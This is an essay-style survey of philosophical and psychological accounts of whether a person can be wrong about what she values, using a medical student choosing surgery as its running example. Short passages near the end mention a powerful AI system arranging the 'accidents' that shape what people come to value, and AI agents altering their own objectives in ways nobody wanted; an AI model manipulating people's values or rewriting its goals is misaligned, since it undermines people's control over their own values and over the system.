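Wentworth and Lorell test Ana's belief about what she values against a pattern in her feelings. Some philosophers instead ask what she would want if she knew more, and Sharon Street asks what follows from the rest of Ana's values. Realists think some things are worth wanting whatever anyone's attitudes are, so Ana could be wrong about surgery even if she would still want it under any conditions.

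Most of these philosophers ask what is good for Ana, or what she has reason to do. Those questions are close to the question of what she values, but not quite the same. If Ana wants surgery that would be bad for her, a friend can call the want a mistake even though she accurately describes what she wants.

### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt described a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person vividly and repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind at the times when they could affect a desire, without praise, blame or pressure from anyone. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process or arise from it.

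Brandt thought that several kinds of desire would tend to fade, including desires that rest on false beliefs and attitudes that children pick up from their parents without experiencing the thing itself. Ana's wish to be a surgeon may be of both kinds. To test it, she would remind herself, whenever she pictured her future, that surgeons rarely see a patient for long and that her father's pleasure at her graduation won't sustain her through an ordinary day in the operating theatre. If the wish eventually faded, Brandt would call it irrational.

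The test can go wrong in two ways. A desire can survive just because it is hard to change. If Ana's family instilled the wish so early that no fact could shift it, it would count as rational, and Brandt accepted this. Vivid facts can also destroy a desire that had nothing wrong with it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that someone who kept picturing what goes on inside other diners' bodies might lose all wish to eat in company, but that person wouldn't have learned that dinner parties are worthless.

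Brandt counted only facts available to the science of the person's own time. Loeb (1995) thought theories like Brandt's untenable and objected that this limit makes what is good for people depend implausibly on when they live. If night shifts harmed Ana in a way nobody would discover until after her death, the harm couldn't count against surgery under Brandt's test.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

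Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, let the standard draw on all the facts, including undiscovered ones. He imagined giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings. The resulting person, A+, also reasons perfectly about means to ends. Railton asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were to find himself in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. Whatever would satisfy the former want is good for A.

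The difference matters because A+ has unusual wants. For example, he presumably doesn't want to learn anything, since he already knows everything. If A copied his wants, A would stop learning, but A+ might well want someone in A's position to be curious.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with a bad stomach who craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and knows how much Lonnie would dislike the alternative, so he might want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants fitted his interests better, whether through knowledge or luck.

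On this account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because of Lonnie-Plus's opinion. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. Railton compares this to an ideally informed observer who gives a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The observer gives that estimate because it is the actual chance.

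Ana-Plus would know how Ana's thousandth operation would feel, how long her father would stay disappointed, and whether her boredom would lift after her exams. She might want Ana to keep wanting surgery, or to want general practice instead. Ana's wish to be keener on anatomy and her dread of it could both be mistaken. Ana-Plus's verdict is still a sort of metapreference, since it is about what Ana should prefer, but Ana can't discover it just by asking herself what she would like to want.

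Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that an adviser like Ana-Plus can't want Ana to want something that it would be irrational for Ana to want. Whether a new desire is rational depends on how Ana could come to have it. Suppose Ana-Plus knows that Ana would love pathology but could tell her nothing beforehand that would make sense of the desire. Then Ana-Plus couldn't reasonably want her to want pathology, however happy it would make her.

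Facts alone may not tell Ana enough. She could memorise a surgeon's timetable and still have no idea what six hours at an operating table are like. Lewis's test for what is good accounts for this because it depends on what people would desire to desire if they could imagine it vividly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used the idea of an informed self in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) to propose a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would aim for roughly what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, someone asks for box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving them box A would follow the request and defeat its purpose. Yudkowsky also saw that a person's extrapolated wishes might be unpredictable or contradictory, and he wanted the AI to be cautious about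 acting on them in those cases.

Unlike Brandt and Railton, Yudkowsky added people's wishes about themselves to the informed self. But the writer Gwern pointed out in *Against utilitarianism* that the proposals are so similar that objections to one could also undermine the others.

### Can one mind take in every life?

To advise Ana, Ana-Plus has to compare lives as a surgeon, a family doctor and perhaps a winegrower, and know what each is like from the inside. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this is unworkable. If she lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, her memories would change her experience of the later ones. She could never learn what life is like for an Amish farmer who has no idea what the rest of society offers, because she would already know what it offers.

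Suppose instead that she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. As a surgeon she loved surgery, but as a winegrower she thought surgery was a waste of a life. She would remember both opinions and still need some way to choose between them.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's broader complaint that the limits these philosophers imagine away help shape how people value things. Ana may care about a frightened patient partly because she, too, has one life and doesn't know how it will end.

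Rosati (1995) asked whether anyone can evaluate possible lives except from the standpoint of one of them. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, reports a further objection that what is good for a person has to connect with what that person cares about. Ana-Plus may have changed so much that Ana has no reason to listen to her.

Beaulieu (1997) replied that people's motives already include ideals about what kind of person to be, so an informed self can take those ideals into account. If Ana wants to be someone who finishes what she starts, Ana-Plus will know that and weigh it with everything else. This answers part of Rosati's objection, but Ana-Plus still has to decide how much that ideal should count against years of boredom.

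Gwern replied that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, which no moral theory could supply. A commenter argued more simply that if Alice spends a day reading a good book and angry baboons spend the day beating up Bob, anyone can tell whose day was better. Ana may likewise need only a rough comparison of three careers. Railton did not require a single answer either, since he allowed that several sets of wants could be equally good for a person.

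These replies work if Ana-Plus is only an adviser, because advice can be useful without being perfect. They are less convincing if her verdict is what makes a career good for Ana. In that case Ana-Plus could not be wrong, so anyone who admits that she could be is relying on some other standard.

### Why should the conditions be better?

David Enoch raised a general form of this difficulty in "Why Idealize?" (2005). In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, he argues that people make sure a watch's battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a weak battery may make the watch wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery would do no harm, since any reading would be correct.

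Enoch asked the same question about desires. If surgery is good or bad for Ana whatever she wants, it makes obvious sense to consult her when she is calm and well informed, because she is then more likely to be right. But if her desires make the surgery good for her, nobody can dismiss her present desires as unreliable, because there is no independent fact for them to be reliable about.

Railton can give part of an answer, because he thinks facts about Lonnie's body make clear liquids good for him. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, just as a good watch shows the right time. But dehydration is a reason not to drink milk only because Lonnie minds feeling ill, or would mind it if he were informed. Enoch can still ask why an informed man's attitudes should decide which facts matter and how much.

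Sobel had attacked full-information accounts, but in 2009 he defended idealising against Enoch. He argued, roughly, that the attitudes that matter are people's attitudes to things as they really are. Ana wants to be a surgeon and imagines knowing her patients for years, so her desire is partly for a job that doesn't exist. Informing her is a way to find out her attitude to the real job, and we can do this without assuming that the job is good or bad independently of what she wants. Other defenders compare values with colours. A tomato is red if it looks red to normal eyes in daylight, and people can say so without believing that redness is independent of sight.

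Enoch was not persuaded. He begins his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, by observing that these philosophers rarely let all of a person's actual responses count. Sobel's defence works well for errors about the world, so it covers Ana if she was wrong about the job. It gives less support to other improvements philosophers often add, such as calm or empathy, because an angry Ana may know as much about surgery as a calm one. The comparison with colours is weak here too. People picked daylight because it suited them, and preferring a calm Ana's verdict may likewise be a metapreference.

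The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in a 2021 essay. In one of his cases, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness without changing anything deeper about himself. In another, Betty feels passionately about a cause because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice. Betty may already know everything about the cause, so correcting her means rejecting her passion because of where it came from.

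Ana is like Alfred if she has the wrong idea of surgery, and like Betty if she wants it because it would please her family. Carlsmith suspected that people find informed selves more attractive than they should because they have cases like Alfred's in mind.

### Informed selves who disagree

Carlsmith also thought a being with full information would be very unlike the person it came from. He imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world contains vast numbers of tiny mirrored machines. They compute something the being can describe to him only as a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. The being tells him that creating happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith wondered whether it had seen something precious or gone wrong, and whether that question had an answer.

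There could also be many such beings with different wants, because the order in which people learn things can affect what they come to care about. One Ana might read a stirring novel about surgeons and then spend a month in a hospice, while another did the same things in the opposite order. Both would have the same information but could want different careers. Railton hoped that the order would not matter in the end, though he admitted that this was "a big 'if'". He noted that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well. This is weak support, since people who want the same things also tend to look for the same facts.

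It doesn't help to ask each informed self whether she approves of how she became who she is. A surgeon whom the novel converted will probably say that it opened her eyes. Someone who brainwashed Ana into loving surgery could easily arrange for her to say the same.

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a related problem that ordinary people can face. Suppose you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. Your preferences then can't provide a stable standard, because they change with the choice they were supposed to judge. Ana would face this problem if surgeons envied family doctors' time with patients and family doctors envied surgeons' skill. Railton tied what is good for a person to facts that hold at a particular time, and set aside the problems that arise when interests change.

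Carlsmith suggested that people might tolerate some disagreement among their informed selves. None of his plausible informed selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if they agreed on little else. If every informed version of Ana would leave surgery, but half would choose general practice and half psychiatry, Ana is wrong to stay, though there may be no fact about which of the two she should choose.

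Lukas Gloor, who wrote a series of posts on moral anti-realism, used idealised values to explain how people can be uncertain about morality without believing in objective moral truths. On his account, they are uncertain about what they would value after reflecting under conditions they trust. His own favourite conditions include a comfortable retreat and an extremely capable AI adviser, which could run simulations to show him, for example, what he would have valued if he had met the same ideas in a different order.

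Gloor recognised that someone has to set up this reflection and decide when to end it. More open-minded people let it change almost anything, while more conservative people protect some convictions from the start. He thought neither approach is always better. Reflection is worth more to people who expect it to change their minds, and people with firm convictions risk losing something they care about. If Ana is sure she wants to work with the sick and unsure only about the specialty, she could protect that conviction and reflect on which specialty to choose. If reflection then turned her into a winegrower, it would have gone wrong by her present standards, even if it used only true facts.

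This makes the result easier for Ana to trust, but it limits what she can discover. A conviction she protects from reflection can never turn out to be mistaken, and at twenty she might have protected her conviction about surgery.

### What follows from her other values

In "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), Sharon Street argued that a judgement about what someone has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's other value judgements, together with the ordinary facts. This standard does not require an all-knowing adviser.

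Street can explain where her standard gets its authority. Suppose Ana says that she has the strongest possible reason to become a surgeon, knows that surgeons have to pass anatomy, and insists that she has no reason at all to study it. She either doesn't mean what she says or doesn't understand it. Street thinks that standards like this come with valuing anything, so nobody has to impose them on Ana. Facts matter because Ana's own values apply to the real world. This is at least a partial answer to Enoch.

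Suppose Ana makes three judgements:

- Medicine is worth doing mainly because doctors get to know the people they help.
- She should become a surgeon.
- People should finish what they start.

If surgeons seldom get to know their patients, the first judgement counts against the second. Ana could then be wrong about surgery even if she were delighted with her plan and had no wish to change it. But the third judgement favours carrying on. She could restore consistency by giving up surgery or by deciding that skill matters more than getting to know patients. Consistency alone doesn't determine which she should do.

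Street thinks the answer depends on which judgement is more deeply Ana's own. That depends on how strongly she holds each judgement and how central it is to her others. If most of what Ana admires in doctors involves knowing their patients, and little else in her life depends on finishing what she starts, she should leave surgery. If the two judgements are equally deep, there may be no answer.

Like the weights in Armstrong's procedure, depth doesn't show whether a judgement deserves its influence. Ana's family may have made becoming a surgeon so central to how she thinks of herself that most of her other judgements now support it. The judgement her friend suspects most would then be the one least likely to count as a mistake by the standard of depth.

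Arpaly's chemistry student, Emily, fits Street's view better. Her judgement that she should stay in chemistry conflicted with her other beliefs and desires, so it was mistaken even though she endorsed it. But this depends on counting concerns that Emily had never put into words. If only her considered judgements counted, her restlessness would not be a reason to leave unless she already thought that restlessness was a reason to leave.

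Street's standard also gives no grounds for criticising a perfectly consistent person for having terrible values. If the Roman emperor Caligula valued torturing people above everything, and nothing else he valued counted against it, he would not be mistaken about his reasons. Street accepts this, though real people are rarely so consistent.

### Values that don't depend on anyone

A realist can say that Caligula was wrong because torture is bad regardless of what anyone values. Railton calls himself a realist too, but on his account what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie is like. Carlsmith's *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a stronger view, that there are facts about value beyond the facts of the natural world. Enoch defends a view of this kind, so he can easily explain why Ana should think carefully before she decides.

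On this view, misjudging one's values can include misjudging what is good. Suppose Ana cares about doing work that is really worth doing, and she wants to be a surgeon because she believes surgery is the most worthwhile work open to her. If that belief is false, she is wrong about which work would fulfill her own aim, so a friend could tell her both that she wants the wrong thing and that she is mistaken by her own standard.

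Realism about careers may still sound excessive. Kirwin suggests that people find realism absurd about matters like ice cream flavours because it seems acceptable for tastes to differ. A realist can agree and add that many careers are good. Ana might then make no error in choosing either surgery or general practice, but she might still be wrong to want prestige for its own sake.

Street doubted that anyone could find out about such values. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she argued that evolution has strongly influenced what people value, for instance by favouring parents who cared about their children. If independent facts about value played no part in this, people would value the right things only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists who say that people evolved to recognise those facts have to explain how recognising them helped anyone to survive, since caring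 about children helps the children survive whether or not it is good.

Enoch answered that survival is at least somewhat good, so evolution would have pushed people towards some good things without anyone having to perceive that they were good. That reply assumes we know something about what is good, which is the kind of knowledge Street was questioning. Even if it works, it does more to support Ana's belief that health and friendship are good than to help her choose a specialty.

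Realists also have to explain how facts about value could affect what people want. One simple explanation is the desire-as-belief thesis, on which wanting something is just believing it would be good. On this view, if Ana found out that surgery wasn't good, she would automatically want it less. Lewis argued in "Desire as Belief" (1988) that the thesis can't be right.

His argument used the standard theory that how strongly a person desires something depends on how good they expect things to be if it happens. In a simplified version with invented numbers, Ana thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she will become a surgeon and a 0.6 chance that it would be good if she did, and she treats these as independent.

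| | It would be good | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| She becomes a surgeon | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| She doesn't | 0.30 | 0.20 |

On a scale where a good outcome counts as 1 and any other as 0, her desire to be a surgeon has a strength of 0.6, which matches her belief. A reliable source then tells her that the case in the bottom right-hand corner is false. The probabilities of the remaining cases add up to 0.80, so the chance that becoming a surgeon would be good rises to 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 0.75. But her desire stays at 0.6, because it depends only on the row in which she becomes a surgeon, and the news ruled out nothing in that row. Her belief and her desire now differ, contrary to the thesis that they are the same thing.

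In 1989, the philosopher Huw Price suggested instead matching the desire to how likely Ana thinks it is that surgery would be good, supposing that she becomes a surgeon. That probability is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6, both before and after the news. So Lewis's argument rules out the simplest connection between desire and belief, but not every connection.

A realist can also do without any such connection and accept that Ana might believe surgery is good without wanting it. But then she might not care at all about the values that make her wrong. Carlsmith imagined people who discover an overriding duty to produce as much helium as possible, understand everything about it, and still have no desire to make any. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that makes this seem wrong, which is that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely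 alien to that person's own aims. If the best life for Ana were one she would always find dreary, however well she understood it, it is hard to see how it would be good for *her*.

Some realists reply that anyone who fully understood what is good would want it. They then have to explain how a fact could motivate someone without appealing to a desire they already have. Others reply that the fault can lie in the person. If Ana were exhausted and depressed in her third year, she might feel nothing for her friends, and nobody would conclude that friendship had stopped being good for her. This shows that something can be good for a person who is temporarily indifferent to it. The reply is much less convincing if nothing is wrong with Ana and she never comes to care about friendship.

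Here is what each standard would count as a mistake in Ana's wish to be a surgeon, and what it would let pass:

| Standard | Ana's wish is a mistake if | What would not count as a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt's surviving desires | It would fade as she vividly and repeatedly recalled the facts | A wish so ingrained that no fact could shift it |
| Railton's informed adviser | Ana-Plus would not want her, in her actual position, to want surgery | An unattractive wish that suits the way she is made |
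| Lewis's imaginative acquaintance | She wouldn't want to want surgery if she could fully imagine it | A shallow wish that she would still want to have |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | She would drop it if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wishes she were | A wish on which her extrapolated selves disagree |
| Street's constructivism | It conflicts with what follows from her deeper values and the facts | A bad wish that fits all her other values |
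| Realism | Surgery is not worth wanting, whatever she or anyone else thinks | A wish for something worthwhile that she would never enjoy |

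## What if there is no fact about what a person really values?

All of these standards except realism start from something in Ana, such as the desires she would keep if she knew the facts, or the judgements most deeply her own. A sceptic thinks there may be nothing in her that settles the question of surgery. Ana gives one answer at dinner with her father and another after a dull morning in the operating theatre, and on this view neither is her real answer, because she doesn't have one. Her friend then has no mistake to look for. Hindsight won't settle the question either, because it only gives her a third answer.

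Wentworth allowed that people's estimates of their own values might match nothing outside the brain's own model. The evidence for this sceptical view comes mostly from experiments in which people's answers about very simple things depend on how the question is asked.

### Two answers about the same bets

Consider a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same:

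Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students this pair and others like it, and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Students who prefer the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. But when they had picked the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83 per cent of the time, and 127 of the 173 did so every time.

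Carelessness doesn't explain this, because random slips should have produced roughly as many reversals in each direction, and students who had picked the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 6 per cent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. One participant said he had "two different perspectives on the problem".

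People who answer this way can lose money. On average, the students asked $3.56 more than the expected payout for a long shot and 7 cents less for a safe bet. Someone who priced the pair above this way, and would also buy at those prices, would pay $7.50 for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet they prefer, and sell that for $3.88. They would lose $3.62 without playing either bet, and could lose it again by repeating the trades.

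In a smaller experiment with real money, the researchers explained such inconsistencies to 11 students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three changed one only after hearing how they could lose money. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers showed their true feelings about the bets.

According to Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the psychologists' work on preference reversals as it applied to economics. They designed their experiments to address thirteen possible faults in that work, including the fact that psychologists had run it, but the reversals remained. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

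Slovic describes another study that is more directly about people's values. Participants chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also said how much money each improvement was worth to them. Forty-one per cent chose the clean air but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic's explanation is that people look for reasons when they choose, and there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air, whereas a computer brings actual prices to mind. A sceptic would say there is no further fact about which of the two these people cared about more, because their preferences didn't exist until they were asked.

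But two ways of measuring a preference can disagree even when there is a fact about what the person prefers. In 1990 Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman looked for the source of the disagreement by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of cash. Nearly two-thirds of the reversals occurred because people overpriced the long shot. For example, someone might ask $7.50 for it but prefer $6 in cash to playing it. That looks like a mistake about price, although Slovic warns that it doesn't make people's choices their "true" preferences.

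Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people expressed a bet's worth as a probability instead of a sum of money. A model in which people choose partly at random could explain the rest. If they are right, the reversals come from a problem with pricing and some inconsistency in choosing, and people could still have a settled preference between the bets. This reply works less well for the clean air and the computer, because neither way of asking is obviously faulty.

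### Prices that depend on a random number

In 2003 the behavioural economists Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

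The students may have known too little about keyboards, so the researchers turned to something people could fully judge by trying it. They played 132 people a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents, then asked everyone how much they would need to be paid. People who had considered 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents wanted about 60. The gap did not close over nine rounds.

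Yet people asked for more money to hear longer noises, on average 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 cents for thirty and 66 cents for a minute. Ariely and colleagues concluded that a person's first answer is partly accidental and that later answers are consistent with it. An observer who saw only the later answers would think that stable preferences had produced them. If Ana first said she wanted to be a surgeon because a teacher happened to ask her the day after she watched a hospital drama, her later choices of subjects could be consistent with that answer and tell us nothing about what she valued before she gave it.

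This would be strong evidence for the sceptic if it were reliable. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the keyboard experiment with students in Los Angeles and computer-generated random numbers. Students with numbers of 80 or more offered $28 on average for a keyboard, and those with numbers below 20 offered $31. The correlation between the number and the offer was close to zero for all six products, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in the original study. When students named selling prices instead, only one product showed an effect that was unlikely to be chance, and simple gambles showed no effect.

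Fudenberg and colleagues used slightly different products and worked in a laboratory instead of a classroom, and they accepted that these changes might explain the difference. But if such small changes can remove the effect, the effect can't support a general theory about people's values.

In "One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer" (2014), Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a weaker effect than the original study had. They also explained why a surprising first result deserves caution. Suppose one surprising hypothesis in ten is true, and researchers detect 80 per cent of real effects but also report an effect in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. Out of 1,000 such hypotheses, researchers will confirm 80 true ones and 45 false ones. Preference reversals are better evidence for the sceptic, because even researchers who wanted to get rid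 of them replicated them.

### Does practice reveal a preference or create one?

In 1996, Plott proposed a different explanation for results like these, the "discovered preference hypothesis". It holds that people respond impulsively to unfamiliar choices, but with practice, feedback and good incentives they discover stable preferences and act on them. Slovic's review contains some support for this. Two teams finally eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

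However, a trader who loses money whenever her answers conflict will soon make them agree, whatever she values. Plott would have better evidence if people who started with different answers reached the same one through practice. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid against each other to be paid for listening to the noise. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. Over nine rounds, bids became more alike within each group, but the two kinds of group did not converge. The 10-cent groups earned an average of 8 cents a sound, and the $1 groups earned 59 cents. The bidders had come to agree with others in their group without discovering what the noise was worth to them. But only 53 people took part, and the replications give reason to doubt that the effect is usually so large.

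Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, thought most researchers favoured a middle position, in which people construct their preferences when something is new to them. If those preferences later become stable, we can't tell from this whether practice revealed them or created them. After ten years of operating, Ana might know exactly how she feels about it, but that wouldn't show she felt that way at twenty, when her values may still have been forming. She also gets less practice at the choices that matter most to her. She can try a dish many times, but will probably choose a career only once or twice.

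### The rational person inside

Economists who advise governments have the same problem as Ana's friend. If people's choices contain errors, perhaps a policy should serve the preferences people would have without the errors. In "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this approach rests on an unsupported picture of the mind. The approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them through poor attention, weak self-control and so on. Economists expect to recover the agent's preferences by correcting these distortions.

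Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden objected that there is no psychological evidence for this agent. They discussed a cafeteria customer who chooses cake when it is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is there. An economist might call one of these choices a mistake, but the customer could know all about both foods, reason perfectly, and just feel more like eating cake when he sees it first. In that case, his preference would still depend on the display after the economist had corrected every error of fact or logic.

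Their criticism still allows for some mistakes. If he takes the fruit because he wrongly believes the cake contains nuts, anyone can correct him without supposing a rational agent inside him. They deny only that correcting such errors must leave a single consistent ranking. This objection applies less to Wentworth than to the economists, because he requires only a pattern in a person's feelings. But if Ana's feelings about surgery depend on whether her father is in the room, the best description of the pattern may have to mention him, and then it won't determine how much she values surgery in general.

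Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already suggested how economists could manage without a hidden ranking, in "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009). Their rule ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. If the choice varies with circumstances that don't change the options themselves, such as the order in which someone lists them, the two stay unranked. Suppose Ana's choices among three careers depend on when someone asks:

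| When someone asks | Her order of preference |
|---|---|
| At dinner with her father | Surgery, general practice, leaving medicine |
| After a dull morning in the operating theatre | General practice, leaving medicine, surgery |
| On holiday with friends | General practice, surgery, leaving medicine |

She never chooses to leave medicine when she could be a general practitioner, so general practice ranks above leaving. Surgery remains unranked against either option. An adviser who followed the rule could tell her not to leave medicine while general practice was open to her, but could not advise her on whether to choose general practice over surgery.

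The rule also works for prices. If the same student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one, she is better off buying it for less than $16 and worse off buying it for more than $56. Between those prices, her choices don't show whether buying it makes her better or worse off.

The more circumstances economists include, the fewer options the rule can rank. One miserable night on which Ana would rather leave medicine than stay in it would remove the only ranking in the table. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let economists leave out choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This is reasonable if Ana misread a job advertisement, but she understands her options when she has dinner with her father. Leaving out those dinners would rank general practice above surgery, but only by assuming that what she says when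 her father isn't listening reflects her real values and what she says to him doesn't.

### Filling the gaps

Armstrong shares much of the sceptic's view. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* begins with a 1950 survey of Americans. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36 per cent said yes, and 66 per cent then said American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When interviewers asked about American journalists first, 90 per cent said yes to that question and 73 per cent said yes to the one about communist journalists.

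Armstrong thought some of these people probably had firm views about press freedom or national security, but most had weaker attachments to both, and the first question brought one of those attachments to mind. He thought it was a mistake to ask what they "really" valued. The figures give a rough idea of how many people had no firm answer. If the two groups were alike, and the question order pushed nobody against the overall trend, 36 per cent would have let the communists report whichever question came first, and 27 per cent would have refused either way. The other 37 per cent would have changed their answer depending on the order.

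A defender of the mistake view could answer that those 37 per cent cared about fairness all along. After demanding freedom for American journalists, they realised they should allow it to others, and anyone who hadn't thought of this had made a mistake. That explains the rise from 36 to 73 per cent quite well. It explains the other question less well, because support for the American journalists fell from 90 to 66 per cent when people had just been asked about communists. Those people may have been fair too, but by refusing both groups, so even if they valued fairness, that didn't settle what they thought of a free press.

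Bernheim and Rangel can leave such questions unanswered, but Armstrong wanted a goal that an AI system could act on in situations nobody has faced before. Someone would have to fill the gaps, and he thought there would be several safe ways to do it. Choosing one would depend on values. He also saw a danger in letting later experience fill the gaps. If accidents determine what people come to value, a powerful AI system could arrange the accidents, the kind of influence Kanwal and Tran wanted to limit.

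### When neither option is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that surgery could be neither better nor worse for Ana than general practice without the two being equally good. A standard test shows why. Suppose Ana prefers neither career, and then the hospital adds £500 a year to a surgeon's salary. If the careers had been exactly equal, she could have tossed a coin before the raise, and the extra money should now make her prefer surgery. If she still has no preference, the careers weren't equal.

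Chang says that such options are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way for two things to compare, besides one being better, the other being better, or both being equal. She argues that Mozart was clearly a greater artist than some hopeless sculptor. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang thinks a small improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, although neither is greater and they aren't equal. Critics doubt the step about small improvements, since removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough of them does.

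Chang thinks that in a hard choice, a person can give herself a new reason for one option by committing to it. If Ana commits to general practice, she hasn't found out that it was right for her all along, and committing to surgery wouldn't have been a mistake. But commitment can't make a career good for her if the alternative is clearly better.

A minority of philosophers think hard choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better. The £500 test doesn't refute them. If one career would be far better for Ana and she can't tell which, a small bonus won't help her decide. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would still be hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how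 his mother would fare. That is plausible, but a person can know all the consequences and still be wrong about how much they value each of them, which is the kind of ignorance Wentworth has in mind. So the fact that a choice is hard doesn't show that it has no answer.

Wang's main concern is that AI agents built to find the best option can't recognise hard choices. Many of these agents score each option on several aims, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. A careers program of this kind might give surgery 71 and general practice 69. It would recommend surgery, and nobody could tell from the two numbers that Ana had no preference between the careers.

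Another method discards an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every aim and better on one. This would keep both of Ana's careers, but it also keeps both options when anyone would find the choice easy. In Wang's example, it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake is better as a snack. The method can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one, or from a tie. Wang treats large language models separately, since they can state that a choice is hard.

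Wang thinks that even an AI agent that recognised a hard choice would probably be unable to resolve it as people do. It could pick an option at random, but to commit itself as Ana does, it would have to change its own objectives. It is hard to say whether designers should allow that, because an agent that can change its objectives to settle a choice between two careers might also change them in ways nobody wanted.

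### No facts, or some facts with gaps

A sceptic could claim that there are no facts about what Ana values, or that there are some facts but they have gaps. The experiments support only the second claim. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets so that neither was much better than the other, so their results are not evidence against a firm preference for $1,000 over $1, or for a healthy child over a new keyboard.

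Some of the best evidence for settled preferences comes from Ariely and colleagues' own experiments. In a version of the noise experiment with higher stakes, people with high social security numbers wanted $5.76 on average to listen, and people with low numbers wanted $3.55. But when the same people ranked five minutes of the noise against everyday annoyances, their social security numbers made no reliable difference. On average they ranked the noise as slightly less annoying than missing a bus by a few seconds and slightly more annoying than discovering they had bought spoiled milk. They seem to have known how unpleasant the noise was without having a settled view of how much money they should get for listening to it. This is better evidence than the finding that over 95 per cent of the business students would pay more for a keyboard than for a trackball, since they may just have known that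 keyboards cost more.

People can also lack more than a settled price for something. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes cases in which people had sampled an experience and still had no existing sense of whether it was good or bad. If that can happen with something a person has just tried, it can easily happen with a career that Ana has only imagined.

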